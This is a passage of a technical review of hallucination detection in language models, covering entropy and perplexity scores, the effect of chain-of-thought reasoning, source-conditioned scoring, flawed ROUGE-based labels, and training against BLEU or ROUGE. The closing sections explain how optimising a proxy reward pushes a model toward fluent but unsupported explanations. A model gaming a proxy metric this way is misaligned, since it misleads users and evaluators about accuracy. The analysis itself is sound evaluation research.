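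The median distance was 0.10, and the difference was statistically significant in 72 of the 80 experiments. When they shifted the two sets so that their means were equal, a significant difference in shape remained in all 80, so the averages evidently miss some of the difference between the sets. But 500 answers contain thousands of tokens, and with that many data points even a small difference is significant, so this result does not show that the shape is very useful for judging a single answer.

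Their detector, the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), combines the mean entropy of an answer with its maximum. Let F₀(z) be the share of tokens in known correct answers whose entropy is at most z. Then:

$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\text{mean entropy}) \times F_0(\text{maximum entropy})}$$

If an answer's mean entropy exceeds that of 60 percent of the tokens in correct answers, and its maximum exceeds that of 95 percent, its score is √(0.60 × 0.95), or about 0.75. A higher score is a stronger sign of hallucination. A second version needs no labelled answers, because it calculates F₀ from all the answers and relies on most of them being correct.

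The version without labels did slightly better than perplexity. It had the higher AUROC in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and collection, but the average gain was about 0.005 for Llama 3 8B and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini. Villani and colleagues calculated F₀ and the AUROC from the same 500 answers, so the small advantage might not carry over to new answers.

Maximum token entropy is a less reliable sign of hallucination in long texts, because nearly every long explanation, correct or not, contains a token with high entropy. Often the model is only uncertain about how to begin the next sentence. By definition, 5 percent of the tokens in correct answers have an entropy above the 95th percentile for those tokens. If tokens were independent, a correct answer of 10 tokens would have a 40 percent chance of containing at least one such token. The chance would be 92 percent for 50 tokens and almost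 100 percent for 200.

No statistic based on entropy can detect the confident error in the earlier table. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that when a model hallucinates with high probability, for example because its training data were wrong, its entropies look just like those of a correct answer.

### When the model reasons first

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This makes their answers more accurate, but it also makes the models more confident in the answers they still get wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on multiple-choice questions.

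Each model answered the questions first directly and then after reasoning step by step. In both cases, the AUROC was calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. The table covers the general model Llama 3.1 8B and a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to reason. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, CommonsenseQA of everyday questions, and MMLU of questions from many academic and professional fields.

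| Model and questions | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning | Fall in entropy | AUROC, direct | AUROC, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% | 97.7% | 72% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% | 95.0% | 49% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Llama, MMLU | 80.8% | 91.6% | 54% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% | 87.9% | 93% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% | 72.4% | 93% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
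| DeepSeek, MMLU | 54.6% | 77.4% | 87% | 0.72 | 0.64 |

In every row, reasoning raised accuracy and lowered both the entropy and the AUROC. Some of these figures rest on few errors. After reasoning, Llama got only about 27 of the 1,172 science questions wrong, so its AUROC of 0.77 is imprecise. The DeepSeek model's result on MMLU is much less likely to be due to chance, because it still got more than 3,000 questions wrong there.

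Another possible explanation for part of the fall is that reasoning corrects the errors the model was unsure about and leaves only the ones it was confident about. But Cheng and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model's confidence also rose on the questions it got wrong after reasoning. Its answers to those questions tended to have low probabilities when it answered directly and high ones after it reasoned.

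The likely cause is that a model predicts each word from everything before it, including its own earlier words. In the loan example, the model gave "credit" a probability of 0.05 given only the source. Suppose it first writes, wrongly, "Her credit history shows missed payments." "Credit" is then the natural reason to give, and its probability might rise to 0.9. Because it agrees with the earlier mistake, the false sentence giving her credit as the reason would have a perplexity of 1.89, slightly lower than the 1.91 of the true sentence with only the source before it.

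In their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues tested eight detectors on open questions and news summaries, with four models and three ways of prompting a model to reason. AUROC fell with reasoning prompts in 440 of 768 comparisons, or 57 percent, not far above the half expected if reasoning made no difference. For perplexity alone, it fell in about two thirds. That figure depends heavily on how the researchers decided which answers were wrong. Perplexity's AUROC fell in 41 of 48 comparisons when they matched the wording of a reference answer, but in only about half when they compared meanings.

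The summaries in this study are also a weak test of whether the article supports what a summary says, because Cheng and colleagues graded them by their similarity to a human-written summary. A summary that the article supports could count as a hallucination if it covered different points from the human-written one.

Reasoning also affected more elaborate detectors. Most of them did better than perplexity in this study when the model didn't reason first, but many lost that advantage when it did. Detectors that rely on the model judging its own answer were affected most. One model answered a question about Walter Matthau's first film incorrectly and added that its answer was based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

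Methods that compare several answers generally performed better. The version of SelfCheckGPT that uses a trained model to look for contradictions compared the answer about Matthau with 20 others, only one of which named the correct film, *The Kentuckian*. That one answer was enough to reveal some disagreement, but a detector that relies on such disagreement would need many samples to include a correct answer this rare.

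### Plausible reasons that the source does not support

Perplexity is worst at detecting a hallucination that is more plausible than the truth. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) provides an example, in which language models turned SHAP tables into short narratives explaining automated decisions. A SHAP table lists the features that a prediction program used and how much each one raised or lowered the predicted probability. The predictions concerned credit risk, students' exam results and which football team would have the man of the match.

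The narratives also include reasons that are not in the table. For example, one narrative states that a team's two goals raised its chances and adds that goals are a key factor in a team's performance. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions assumptions. They used GPT-4o to extract each assumption as a single sentence, then measured the sentence's perplexity under Llama 3 8B, a smaller model that was given neither the table nor the rest of the narrative.

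In a test of the method, perplexity rose for 42 of 47 assumptions when each was rewritten by hand to be less reasonable, and fell slightly for the other five. In a simpler example, "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy."

This is a strong result, but the test is easy because each rewritten sentence was compared with its own original, so the topic and most of the words stayed the same. In ordinary use, a developer has no original to compare a sentence with. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues warn that spelling and uncommon phrasing also affect perplexity, and they recommend using it only as a reason to look more closely.

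In the second test, which was more realistic, the researchers reversed the order of the features in each table, flipped the sign of every effect, and asked the models for new narratives. A table might now show that scoring goals had reduced a team's chances. Because the models had to justify nonsense, the researchers expected the perplexity of the assumptions to rise.

| Model that wrote the narratives | Perplexity of assumptions, true tables | Change with reversed tables |
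|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 to 103 | −7 to +13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85 to 93 | −18 to −12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 to 88 | −1 to +14 |
| Mistral Large | 74 to 85 | −16 to −4 |

The ranges come from four repetitions. For two of the four models, perplexity fell in every repetition, so the assumptions scored better when the input was wrong. A second scoring model, Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern.

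Part of the explanation is that the models did not always follow the table. Depending on the model, 15 to 31 percent of the effects in the new narratives had their original, sensible direction instead of the reversed one in the table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had expected about 4 percent. In the student data, the models most commonly corrected the effect of past failures. In the altered table, past failures helped a student to pass, but the models often wrote that they did not.

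Each of these corrections is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the model's input. It is also more believable than the statement it replaces, so it tends to have lower perplexity. A prediction program can behave strangely, and such a narrative is meant to report that behaviour. A score that rewards plausible reasons would favour narratives that hide it.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict between whole models. Differential privacy is a way of training a model so that no single training example has much influence on it. The training program limits each example's effect and adds random noise. The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and lower values are stricter.

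They trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without this protection. The articles included 231 on science and 124 on AI chosen to be new to the model. They then had each version write an article from its title. They checked the results with FactScore, which splits a text into single claims and calculates the share that a reference source supports. The source was the original Wikipedia article, and another language model did the splitting and checking.

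| Version of the model | Claims supported, science articles | Claims supported, AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 56.1% | 37.7% |
| ε = 16 | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| ε = 8 (stricter) | 53.5% | 31.6% |

On the science topics, text from the protected model (ε = 16) often had lower average perplexity than text from the unprotected model, even though less of it was supported. Ramesh and colleagues also plotted perplexity against FactScore for individual texts and found that lower perplexity did not predict better support.

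The differences in FactScore are small, and the automatic checker often disagreed with people about whether the source supported a claim. But human annotators found a gap in the same direction. Among AI articles with relatively high FactScores, they judged that the source supported 54 percent of the unprotected model's claims and 32 percent of the protected model's.

Ramesh and colleagues also found that privacy training made the models' predictions less certain, with probability spread over more candidate words when the protected models read unseen Wikipedia articles. This is compatible with the low perplexity of their output because the two measurements concern different texts. A model's predictions of a human author's next word can be uncertain even if the sentences it generates are predictable, especially with settings that favour likely words, as in this study.

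Some of the errors also recurred across attempts. When Ramesh and colleagues asked for an article on AlphaEvolve, an AI system, the protected models described a video game, with the same invented details in more than one attempt. Among claims that recurred, the ratio of supported to unsupported claims was lower for the protected models in both groups of articles. This is also a problem for methods such as SelfCheckGPT, which treat agreement between answers as a sign of accuracy.

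### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

In both of those studies, the question was whether a text agreed with a particular source. Source-conditioned perplexity addresses that question directly.

BARTScore is a metric of this kind. It uses BART, a language model trained to reconstruct damaged text, to calculate the average log-probability of one text given another. For an explanation given its source, the score is the negative logarithm of source-conditioned perplexity. With the loan example's invented probabilities, the true sentence would score −0.65 and the false one −0.92. Higher is better, so the score ranks them correctly.

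The score still penalises rare words. Suppose the source raises the probability of "remuneration" from 0.0002 to 0.0008. The source supports the sentence "The loan was refused because her remuneration was too low", but that sentence would score −1.34, well below the false one about her credit.

The remedy is the same as in SLOR: subtract what the model would have expected anyway. SLOR subtracts the general frequency of the words. Here, the natural comparison is with the probability of the whole explanation when the source is missing:

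$$\Delta = \ln P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{source}) - \ln P(\text{explanation})$$

A positive value means that the source made the explanation more likely, and a negative value means that it made the explanation less likely. In the loan example only the word that names the reason changes, so the other nine words cancel out:

| Reason given | Probability without the source | Probability with the source | Δ |
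|---|---|---|---|
| income | 0.2 | 0.8 | ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39 |
| remuneration | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | ln(0.0008/0.0002) = +1.39 |
| credit | 0.4 | 0.05 | ln(0.05/0.4) = −2.08 |

The two supported reasons now score the same, and the false one has a clearly different score. "Credit" no longer benefits from being the most common reason for refusing a loan, because this raises both probabilities. The effects of spelling and unusual phrasing should mostly cancel out for the same reason. For the reversed SHAP tables, this kind of score would at least measure whether the table made the narrative more likely, which is the relevant question.

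The difference Δ detects contradictions better than additions. "The loan was refused because her income was too low after she changed jobs" contains a detail that isn't in the source. If the source doesn't change the probabilities of the four words "after she changed jobs", they add nothing to Δ, which stays at +1.39. Dividing by the number of words would lower the score from 0.14 to 0.10 per word, but adding four harmless words would lower it just as much.

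Adding up the words' values can also hide a contradiction. If an explanation has two supported reasons that score +1.39 each and a false one that scores −2.08, its total is +0.69, so it appears supported. Looking at the values separately would reveal the false reason.

The score has no natural cut-off for support either. If a model already gives a reason a probability of 0.95, the source can raise its log-probability by at most ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, however clearly it confirms the reason. A supported but predictable reason could therefore score lower than an unsupported one that the source makes slightly more likely.

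That second case could easily arise, because models tend to give higher probability to words that appeared recently in their input. The loan source mentions the applicant's credit history but describes it as good. A weaker model than the one in the example might raise the probability of "credit" from 0.4 to 0.5 because the word appears in the source, without taking account of what the source says about it. The false reason would then have a Δ of +0.22, so Δ would have the same weakness as word overlap.

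Finally, the result depends on which words the program scores. If the model has already written "Her credit history shows missed payments," it will give "credit" a high probability as the reason with or without the source, so Δ for that word will be close to 0. The source contradicts the earlier sentence and makes it less probable, but a program that scores only the conclusion and treats the reasoning as input would miss the error.

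## What goes wrong when ROUGE decides which answers count as hallucinations?

Calculating an AUROC for perplexity, or for any other detector, requires labels showing which answers are hallucinations. To save time, many researchers use ROUGE to assign these labels. They have a model answer questions that come with short reference answers, and label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is too low. They then evaluate the detector against these labels, so labeling mistakes distort its AUROC.

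*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L is above 0.3, a common cut-off, and reports that this rule agreed well with human verdicts on 200 answers from each of two sets of questions. *Semantic Density* (2024) also uses 0.3, and *HaloScope* (2024) uses 0.5 in a supplementary test. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023) did a similar check by hand, but needed cut-offs of 0.7 to 0.9 to catch at least 90 percent of the wrong answers. A cut-off that works for one model and one set of questions may therefore fail for another.

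### How a cut-off on overlap becomes a limit on length

These studies normally use the F1 version of ROUGE-L. Suppose the reference has m words and an answer of n words contains all of them in order. Recall is then 1 and precision is m/n, so:

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n + m}$$

An answer that contains the whole reference has a ROUGE F1 score above 0.3 only if it is less than about 5.7 times as long as the reference. For the question of who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the reference might be "Jane Austen". The answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" is correct, but its 12 words give it a score of 4/14, or 0.29, so a rule that requires a score above 0.3 labels it a hallucination. An 11-word answer containing "Jane Austen" would score 0.31 and pass.

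The opposite error occurs when a wrong answer is short and shares a word with the reference. "Paris, Texas" shares one of its two words with "Paris, France", so it scores 0.5 and passes as correct.

| Reference | Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L | Label at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | Yes | 0.29 | Hallucination |
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | Yes | 0.15 | Hallucination |
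| Relief | Elevation | Yes | 0 | Hallucination |
| Paris, France | Paris, Texas | No | 0.50 | Correct |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | No | 0.50 | Correct |
| Paris | Paris, founded in 1887 | No | 0.40 | Correct |

The examples about 1813, the features on a topographic map and the length of a television season come from *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025), the main study of this practice. The last row comes from *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026). The answer in the last row names the right city but adds a false date, which can't be detected by comparing the answer with a one-word reference.

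### An earlier definition based on BLEU

Translation researchers had already used word overlap to define hallucinations. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018, often cited as Lee et al.) applied the term to translations "completely untethered from the source material". The researchers made a small change to the source sentence and checked whether the translation changed beyond recognition.

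In *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022), the test compares the translations before and after the change using an adjusted BLEU that counts only single words and word pairs. A score below 0.01 indicates a hallucination. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) uses a variant in which the translation must have a BLEU of at least 20 out of 100 before the change and at most 3 after it.

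This use of BLEU is easier to defend than the 0.3 rule because the overlap has to be almost zero before an output counts as a hallucination. Two accurate translations of nearly the same sentence will usually share some words, and the source sentence limits how long either can be. But the test detects only total breakdowns. Explanation B in the loan example gives the wrong reason, yet it scores 0.84 against the reference if the adjusted BLEU weights single words and word pairs equally.

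The test also misses hallucinations that occur without any change to the source. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) calls these natural hallucinations and notes that finding them by hand slows research. *Probing Causes* tries to find them automatically by applying the same 0.01 cut-off to ordinary translations and their human references. Natural hallucinations are rare in translation, according to *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), but common in summaries and answers to questions. A rule for question answering therefore has to recognise frequent, often small errors, which is much harder than recognising a collapse.

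### The same detectors with two sets of labels

Janiak and colleagues tested how much the choice of labelling method matters. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer between 3,600 and 4,200 questions from each of three collections: NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, here without the passages). They labelled every answer twice, once with a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 and once with an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which compared the answer's meaning with the reference. Refusals counted as hallucinations.

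To find out which labels were better, three people rated 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.723, and ROUGE's was 0.142. Both flagged 95.7 percent of the hallucinations, but only 40.1 percent of the answers ROUGE flagged were hallucinations, compared with 73.6 percent for the judge.

These figures fit a sample with 70 hallucinations, of which each method caught 67. ROUGE also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers, while the judge flagged 24. The paper's table and abstract report that ROUGE catches most hallucinations but has low precision, although one passage mistakenly says the opposite.

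Janiak and colleagues chose the 200 answers to represent cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the agreement figures do not estimate agreement on answers in general. But the disagreement was also large in the full collection. When Mistral answered the NQ-Open questions without seeing any examples, the judge accepted 39.0 percent of its answers and ROUGE accepted 7.8 percent, so the two must have disagreed about at least 31 percent of those answers.

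They then calculated the AUROC of six detectors with each set of labels. Length-normalised entropy and semantic entropy measure uncertainty across several answers to the same question, and semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet use the model's internal activations. The table gives the results for NQ-Open, again without examples, and adds a seventh detector that only measures the length of the answer.

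| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.521 | 0.605 | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| LogDet | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.628 | 0.508 |
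| Length of the answer | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Answer length is the best detector for both models with ROUGE labels, but it is mediocre with the judge's labels, for which semantic entropy is best for both models.

The paper's most prominent figure is a 45.9 percent drop in perplexity's AUROC on Mistral's answers, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper divides the drop by the lower value. Dividing by the original value gives 31 percent. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

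For Llama, perplexity's performance hardly changed on NQ-Open and rose from 0.733 to 0.789 on TriviaQA. The paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is therefore too strong. The results probably differ between the models because Mistral more often ignored the instruction to answer as briefly as possible. On NQ-Open, ROUGE rejected at least 80 percent of the Mistral answers that the judge accepted, compared with at least 44 percent for Llama.

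Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt brought ROUGE's labels closer to the judge's. ROUGE then accepted 28.1 percent of Llama's NQ-Open answers, and the judge accepted 29.2 percent. For Mistral the two rates were still far apart, at 20.9 and 35.8 percent, and perplexity's AUROC still fell from 0.804 to 0.632 when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE's.

### Why bad labels can make a detector look good

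One might expect mistakes in the labels to make every detector look worse. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that this is what happens if the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores. Let c be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and h the share of answers labelled hallucinations that really are hallucinations. Their result simplifies to:

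$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (c + h - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

In the sample of 200 answers, c was about 0.91 and h about 0.40 for ROUGE, so c + h − 1 was 0.31. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to score only 0.59. Every detector's AUROC would shrink towards 0.5 by the same factor, so their ranking would stay the same.

Perplexity could look so much better with ROUGE labels on Mistral's answers only if ROUGE's mistakes tended to coincide with perplexity scores. This happens when the same property of an answer affects both. Length is such a property, as an invented example shows.

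Suppose a model gives 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. In each group, half the answers are 5 words long and half are 20, so length contains no information about correctness and its true AUROC is 0.5. If every reference has two words, and correct answers contain both while wrong answers contain neither, the 0.3 rule accepts only the 50 short correct answers. It labels the other 150 hallucinations, of which 100 are long and 50 are short. A random answer labeled a hallucination is longer than a random answer labeled correct in two thirds of pairs and equally long in the rest. The measured AUROC of length is therefore 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83, instead of 0.5.

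Many real detectors depend on answer length. Janiak and colleagues found that Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama's answers and 0.89 on Mistral's, while eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Semantic entropy's correlations were weaker, at 0.44 and 0.63, which may be why its AUROC changed less than theirs when the labels changed.

Perplexity's correlation with answer length was 0.84 for Llama but −0.42 for Mistral, whose longer answers tended to be more predictable. Since ROUGE labels long answers as hallucinations, high perplexity should have had an AUROC below 0.5 on Mistral's answers, but the reported value is 0.852. None of the AUROCs in the paper's full results is below 0.5, so Janiak and colleagues may have reversed the scores of any detector that would have fallen below it. If they did, the 0.852 means that *low* perplexity matched the label "hallucination", whereas people normally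 treat high perplexity as the sign of one.

Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words, like length, might affect both the ROUGE score and perplexity. If the reference is "low income" and a model answers "insufficient remuneration", the unusual words raise the perplexity and reduce the overlap to 0. The evaluation would then count the high perplexity as a successful detection, even though the answer is correct.

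The two studies disagree about how well answer length predicts hallucination when the labels are reliable. Santilli and colleagues tested four models on four collections of questions. Simple measures of length did about as well as real detectors when the labels came from word overlap, but came last when the labels came from LLM judges. Janiak and colleagues found that length remained useful with the judge's labels. When Mistral was given examples of short answers, the average length of ten answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 over the three collections, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732.

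The different prompts may explain the disagreement. Santilli and colleagues asked for one complete sentence, which leaves less room for answers to vary in length. Janiak and colleagues asked for the briefest possible answer, and a model that doesn't know the answer may be more likely to ramble.

### What happens when every answer is repeated

To isolate the effect of length, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without changing their content. On NQ-Open, the AUROC with ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repeats. It also rose from 0.842 to 0.948 on SQuAD and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. They don't name the detector, but the starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those for perplexity.

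Repetition lowers the ROUGE-L of a correct answer because the answer gets longer while its overlap with the reference stays the same. It raises the detector's AUROC, but the paper presents this as evidence that repetition can manipulate ROUGE scores.

The formula for F1 explains why. With a two-word reference, the 0.3 rule accepts a correct answer of at most 11 words in total. If the answer appears twice, the original can have at most five words, and if it appears five times, at most two:

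| Copies of each answer | Longest original answer that still passes | AUROC on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 words | 0.852 |
| 2 | 5 words | 0.935 |
| 3 | 3 words | 0.955 |
| 5 | 2 words | 0.964 |

With each repeat, the answers labelled correct are increasingly just the shortest ones. Any detector that depends on length can separate them from the rest more easily, so its AUROC rises even though it is no better at finding false statements. This assumes that the researchers relabelled the answers after repeating them. The repetition could also change the detector's scores, since repeated text is easy for language models to predict.

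### Would a different cut-off solve the problem?

ROUGE ranked answers better than its poor agreement with people suggests. Janiak and colleagues also measured how well several scores separated the answers the judge accepted from those it rejected, without choosing a cut-off. For models given no examples, ROUGE had the highest AUROC, 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. BERTScore reached 0.769 and 0.730, and BLEU 0.624 and 0.682.

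Much of the mislabelling comes from the cut-off. A long correct answer may score only 0.15, but many wrong answers score 0, so a lower cut-off could still separate them. With a cut-off of 0.07, a correct answer to a question with a two-word reference could have up to 55 words and still pass.

Valjakka and colleagues give the best evidence on how well ROUGE identifies hallucinations. People checked 900 answers by three small models to 300 questions, looking up facts where the reference was not enough. They labelled an answer a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or contained a false detail. A second annotator checked 300 of them and agreed well with the first (0.81 on the same scale as before). The researchers then chose the best ROUGE-L cut-off for each model on two thirds of its answers and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this until each third had been used for testing.

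The best cut-offs were about 0.07 for two of the models and about 0.03 for Mistral, which gave longer answers. Agreement with the human labels was between 0.35 and 0.47, much better than the 0.142 in the earlier sample, though the two studies used different questions and chose their answers differently. The errors also shifted from mostly false flags to mostly missed hallucinations. Across the three models, ROUGE wrongly flagged 63 of the 499 correct answers and missed 195 of the 401 hallucinations.

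The false answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Eyre and published in 1813" shares one word with the reference "Jane Austen" and has a ROUGE score of 0.14. A cut-off of 0.3 rejects both this answer and the correct version, which names Jane Austen, while a cut-off of 0.07 accepts both. A cut-off of 0.2 would separate them, but it would reject the same correct sentence if the reference were "1813".

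Requiring a ROUGE-L recall of 1 avoids the length penalty, because this rule accepts any answer that contains the whole reference in order, however long the answer is. Santilli and colleagues had four annotators check each of 450 answers, and found that the rule agreed with the annotators better than the other word-overlap rules did, though less well than LLM judges did. However, a model can pass by listing several candidates, such as "Jane Austen or Charlotte Brontë". The rule would also accept a correct answer with a false detail added, such as "Paris, founded in 1887".

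Some researchers instead repeat their tests at several cut-offs. *FUSE* (2026), which presents a detector for models that answer questions about images, reports that its method does best at every ROUGE-L cut-off tested and treats this as a sign of robustness. But when the reference is two words long, an answer can count as correct only if it has at most 38 words at a cut-off of 0.1, or at most six at 0.5. A detector that depends on length could therefore do well at every cut-off. Testing different kinds of labels is more informative. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that a detector's ranking can be improved by choosing a labelling method that suits it.

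Practice is changing slowly. *CHORD* (2026) uses an LLM judge, citing errors in ROUGE labels, but *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still lists BLEU and ROUGE among the common ways to decide whether an answer is correct. Valjakka and colleagues found that a judge's labels can depend heavily on how the prompt defines a hallucination, so switching to a judge does not fully solve the problem.

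### From short answers to long explanations

None of these experiments tested long explanations, where ROUGE would probably err in the other direction. The 0.3 rule rejects so many correct answers because the references are only a few words long. An explanation that contains all of a 50-word reference could be up to 283 words long and still pass.

When references are long, wrong explanations are likely to pass because they share many ordinary words and phrases with the reference. In the loan example, all four unsupported explanations have a ROUGE-L of at least 0.50, so the rule would label them correct. It would label explanation A a hallucination, although the source supports it. The rule would also accept a 200-word explanation that differed from its reference by only one false word.

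The models in these studies also answered from memory, and the labels record whether an answer is correct, not whether a source supports it. These can differ because an explanation can reach the right conclusion for a reason that appears nowhere in its source. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, argues that the way researchers build a test limits what a good score on it can show.

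Tests with source documents confirm that detectors' results on one benchmark may not carry over to others. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), five detectors all had F1 scores above 0.8 on HaluEval, a popular benchmark, but none reached 0.7 on collections of naturally occurring errors in answers based on retrieved documents. Their scores were also 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the source material was longer than 5,000 characters.

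A longer explanation makes more claims and so has more chances to include a false one, which makes length a real warning sign of hallucination as well as a possible source of bias. To separate these two effects, researchers could have people check each statement against the source and label it, then compare the detector with one that only counts words, using explanations of similar length.

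## What happens when a model is trained to raise BLEU or ROUGE?

Developers can use BLEU and ROUGE to change what a model writes, as well as to grade finished text. They can have the model write several texts and keep the one with the best score, or train the model so that high-scoring texts become more likely. Under Goodhart's law, a score stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score that did well in a validation study can fail in either use, because the people in the study rated texts that nobody had optimised for the score.

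### Why a useful score can be a bad target

A weak correlation limits how much a developer can gain. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The Pearson correlation between ROUGE-L and overall quality was 0.30. If scores and ratings both follow bell curves, a summary whose ROUGE-L is two standard deviations above average will typically be only 0.6 standard deviations above average in quality. (The standard deviation measures how far values usually lie from their average.)

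Böhm and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to identify good summaries, which matters more for training. The researchers called a summary good if it ranked among the top two of its article's five summaries and had an average rating of at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Only 39 percent of the summaries selected as good using ROUGE-L met this standard, and 41 percent of those selected using BLEU. ROUGE has a better record at comparing whole systems, but training relies on the scores of individual texts.

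A weak correlation between the metric and human ratings would, on its own, still mean a small improvement. Optimisation does harm when it produces kinds of text that the raters never saw. Among ordinary summaries, those that share more words with the reference tend to be slightly better. But an unreadable string of words that are likely to occur in the reference might share even more.

Selecting explanations by score can also favour false statements that read well. Suppose a model wrote the six loan explanations scored earlier and a program kept the one with the highest score. The program would keep "The loan was refused because her income was too high" if it used BLEU, and the explanation with the invented change of jobs if it used ROUGE-L recall.

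### How a ROUGE reward changes a model

Summarization models usually learn by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of each word in the human reference, given the words before it. This doesn't optimize ROUGE directly, and ROUGE can't simply replace it as the training objective, because the score jumps when a word changes and so provides no useful gradient. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The model writes a text, a program scores it, and training makes the text more likely if its score beats a baseline and less likely if it doesn't.

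Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used this loss, which training tries to minimise:

$$L_{\mathrm{RL}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \ln p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1 \ldots y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

Here x is the source and r is the reward, such as ROUGE-L. The model generates yˢ by picking words at random according to their probabilities, and the baseline text ŷ by always picking the most probable word. The difference r(yˢ) − r(ŷ) is called the advantage. Training makes yˢ more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

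In the loan example, suppose the baseline text has a ROUGE-L of 0.5, like "Her income was too low because the loan was refused." Explanation B, which wrongly attributes the refusal to her credit, scores 0.9, so its advantage is +0.4. Explanation A, which the source supports, scores 0, so its advantage is −0.5.

To see the effect of one update, suppose the model can write only A or B and gives each a probability of 0.5. With a step size of 1 (far larger than in practice), the update works out as follows:

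| Explanation the model happens to write | Advantage | New probability of A | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (false) | +0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A (supported) | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Either way, the false explanation becomes more likely. The source is part of the model's input, but the reward is calculated without it.

The reference would score 1, so giving the right reason does raise ROUGE-L. But changing "credit" to "income" in B adds only 0.1, whereas replacing A's wording with B's adds 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model much harder towards the reference's phrasing than towards its facts. If the reference contains a reason that isn't in the source, the same reward teaches the model to invent such reasons.

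### Higher ROUGE, worse summaries

Paulus and colleagues trained three versions of a summariser on CNN and Daily Mail articles. One used maximum likelihood only. The second started from that model and continued with ROUGE-L as its only reward. The third combined the two losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\mathrm{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\mathrm{ML}}$$

They set γ to 0.9984 to allow for the different sizes of the two losses. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well a summary captured the article's important parts.

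| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

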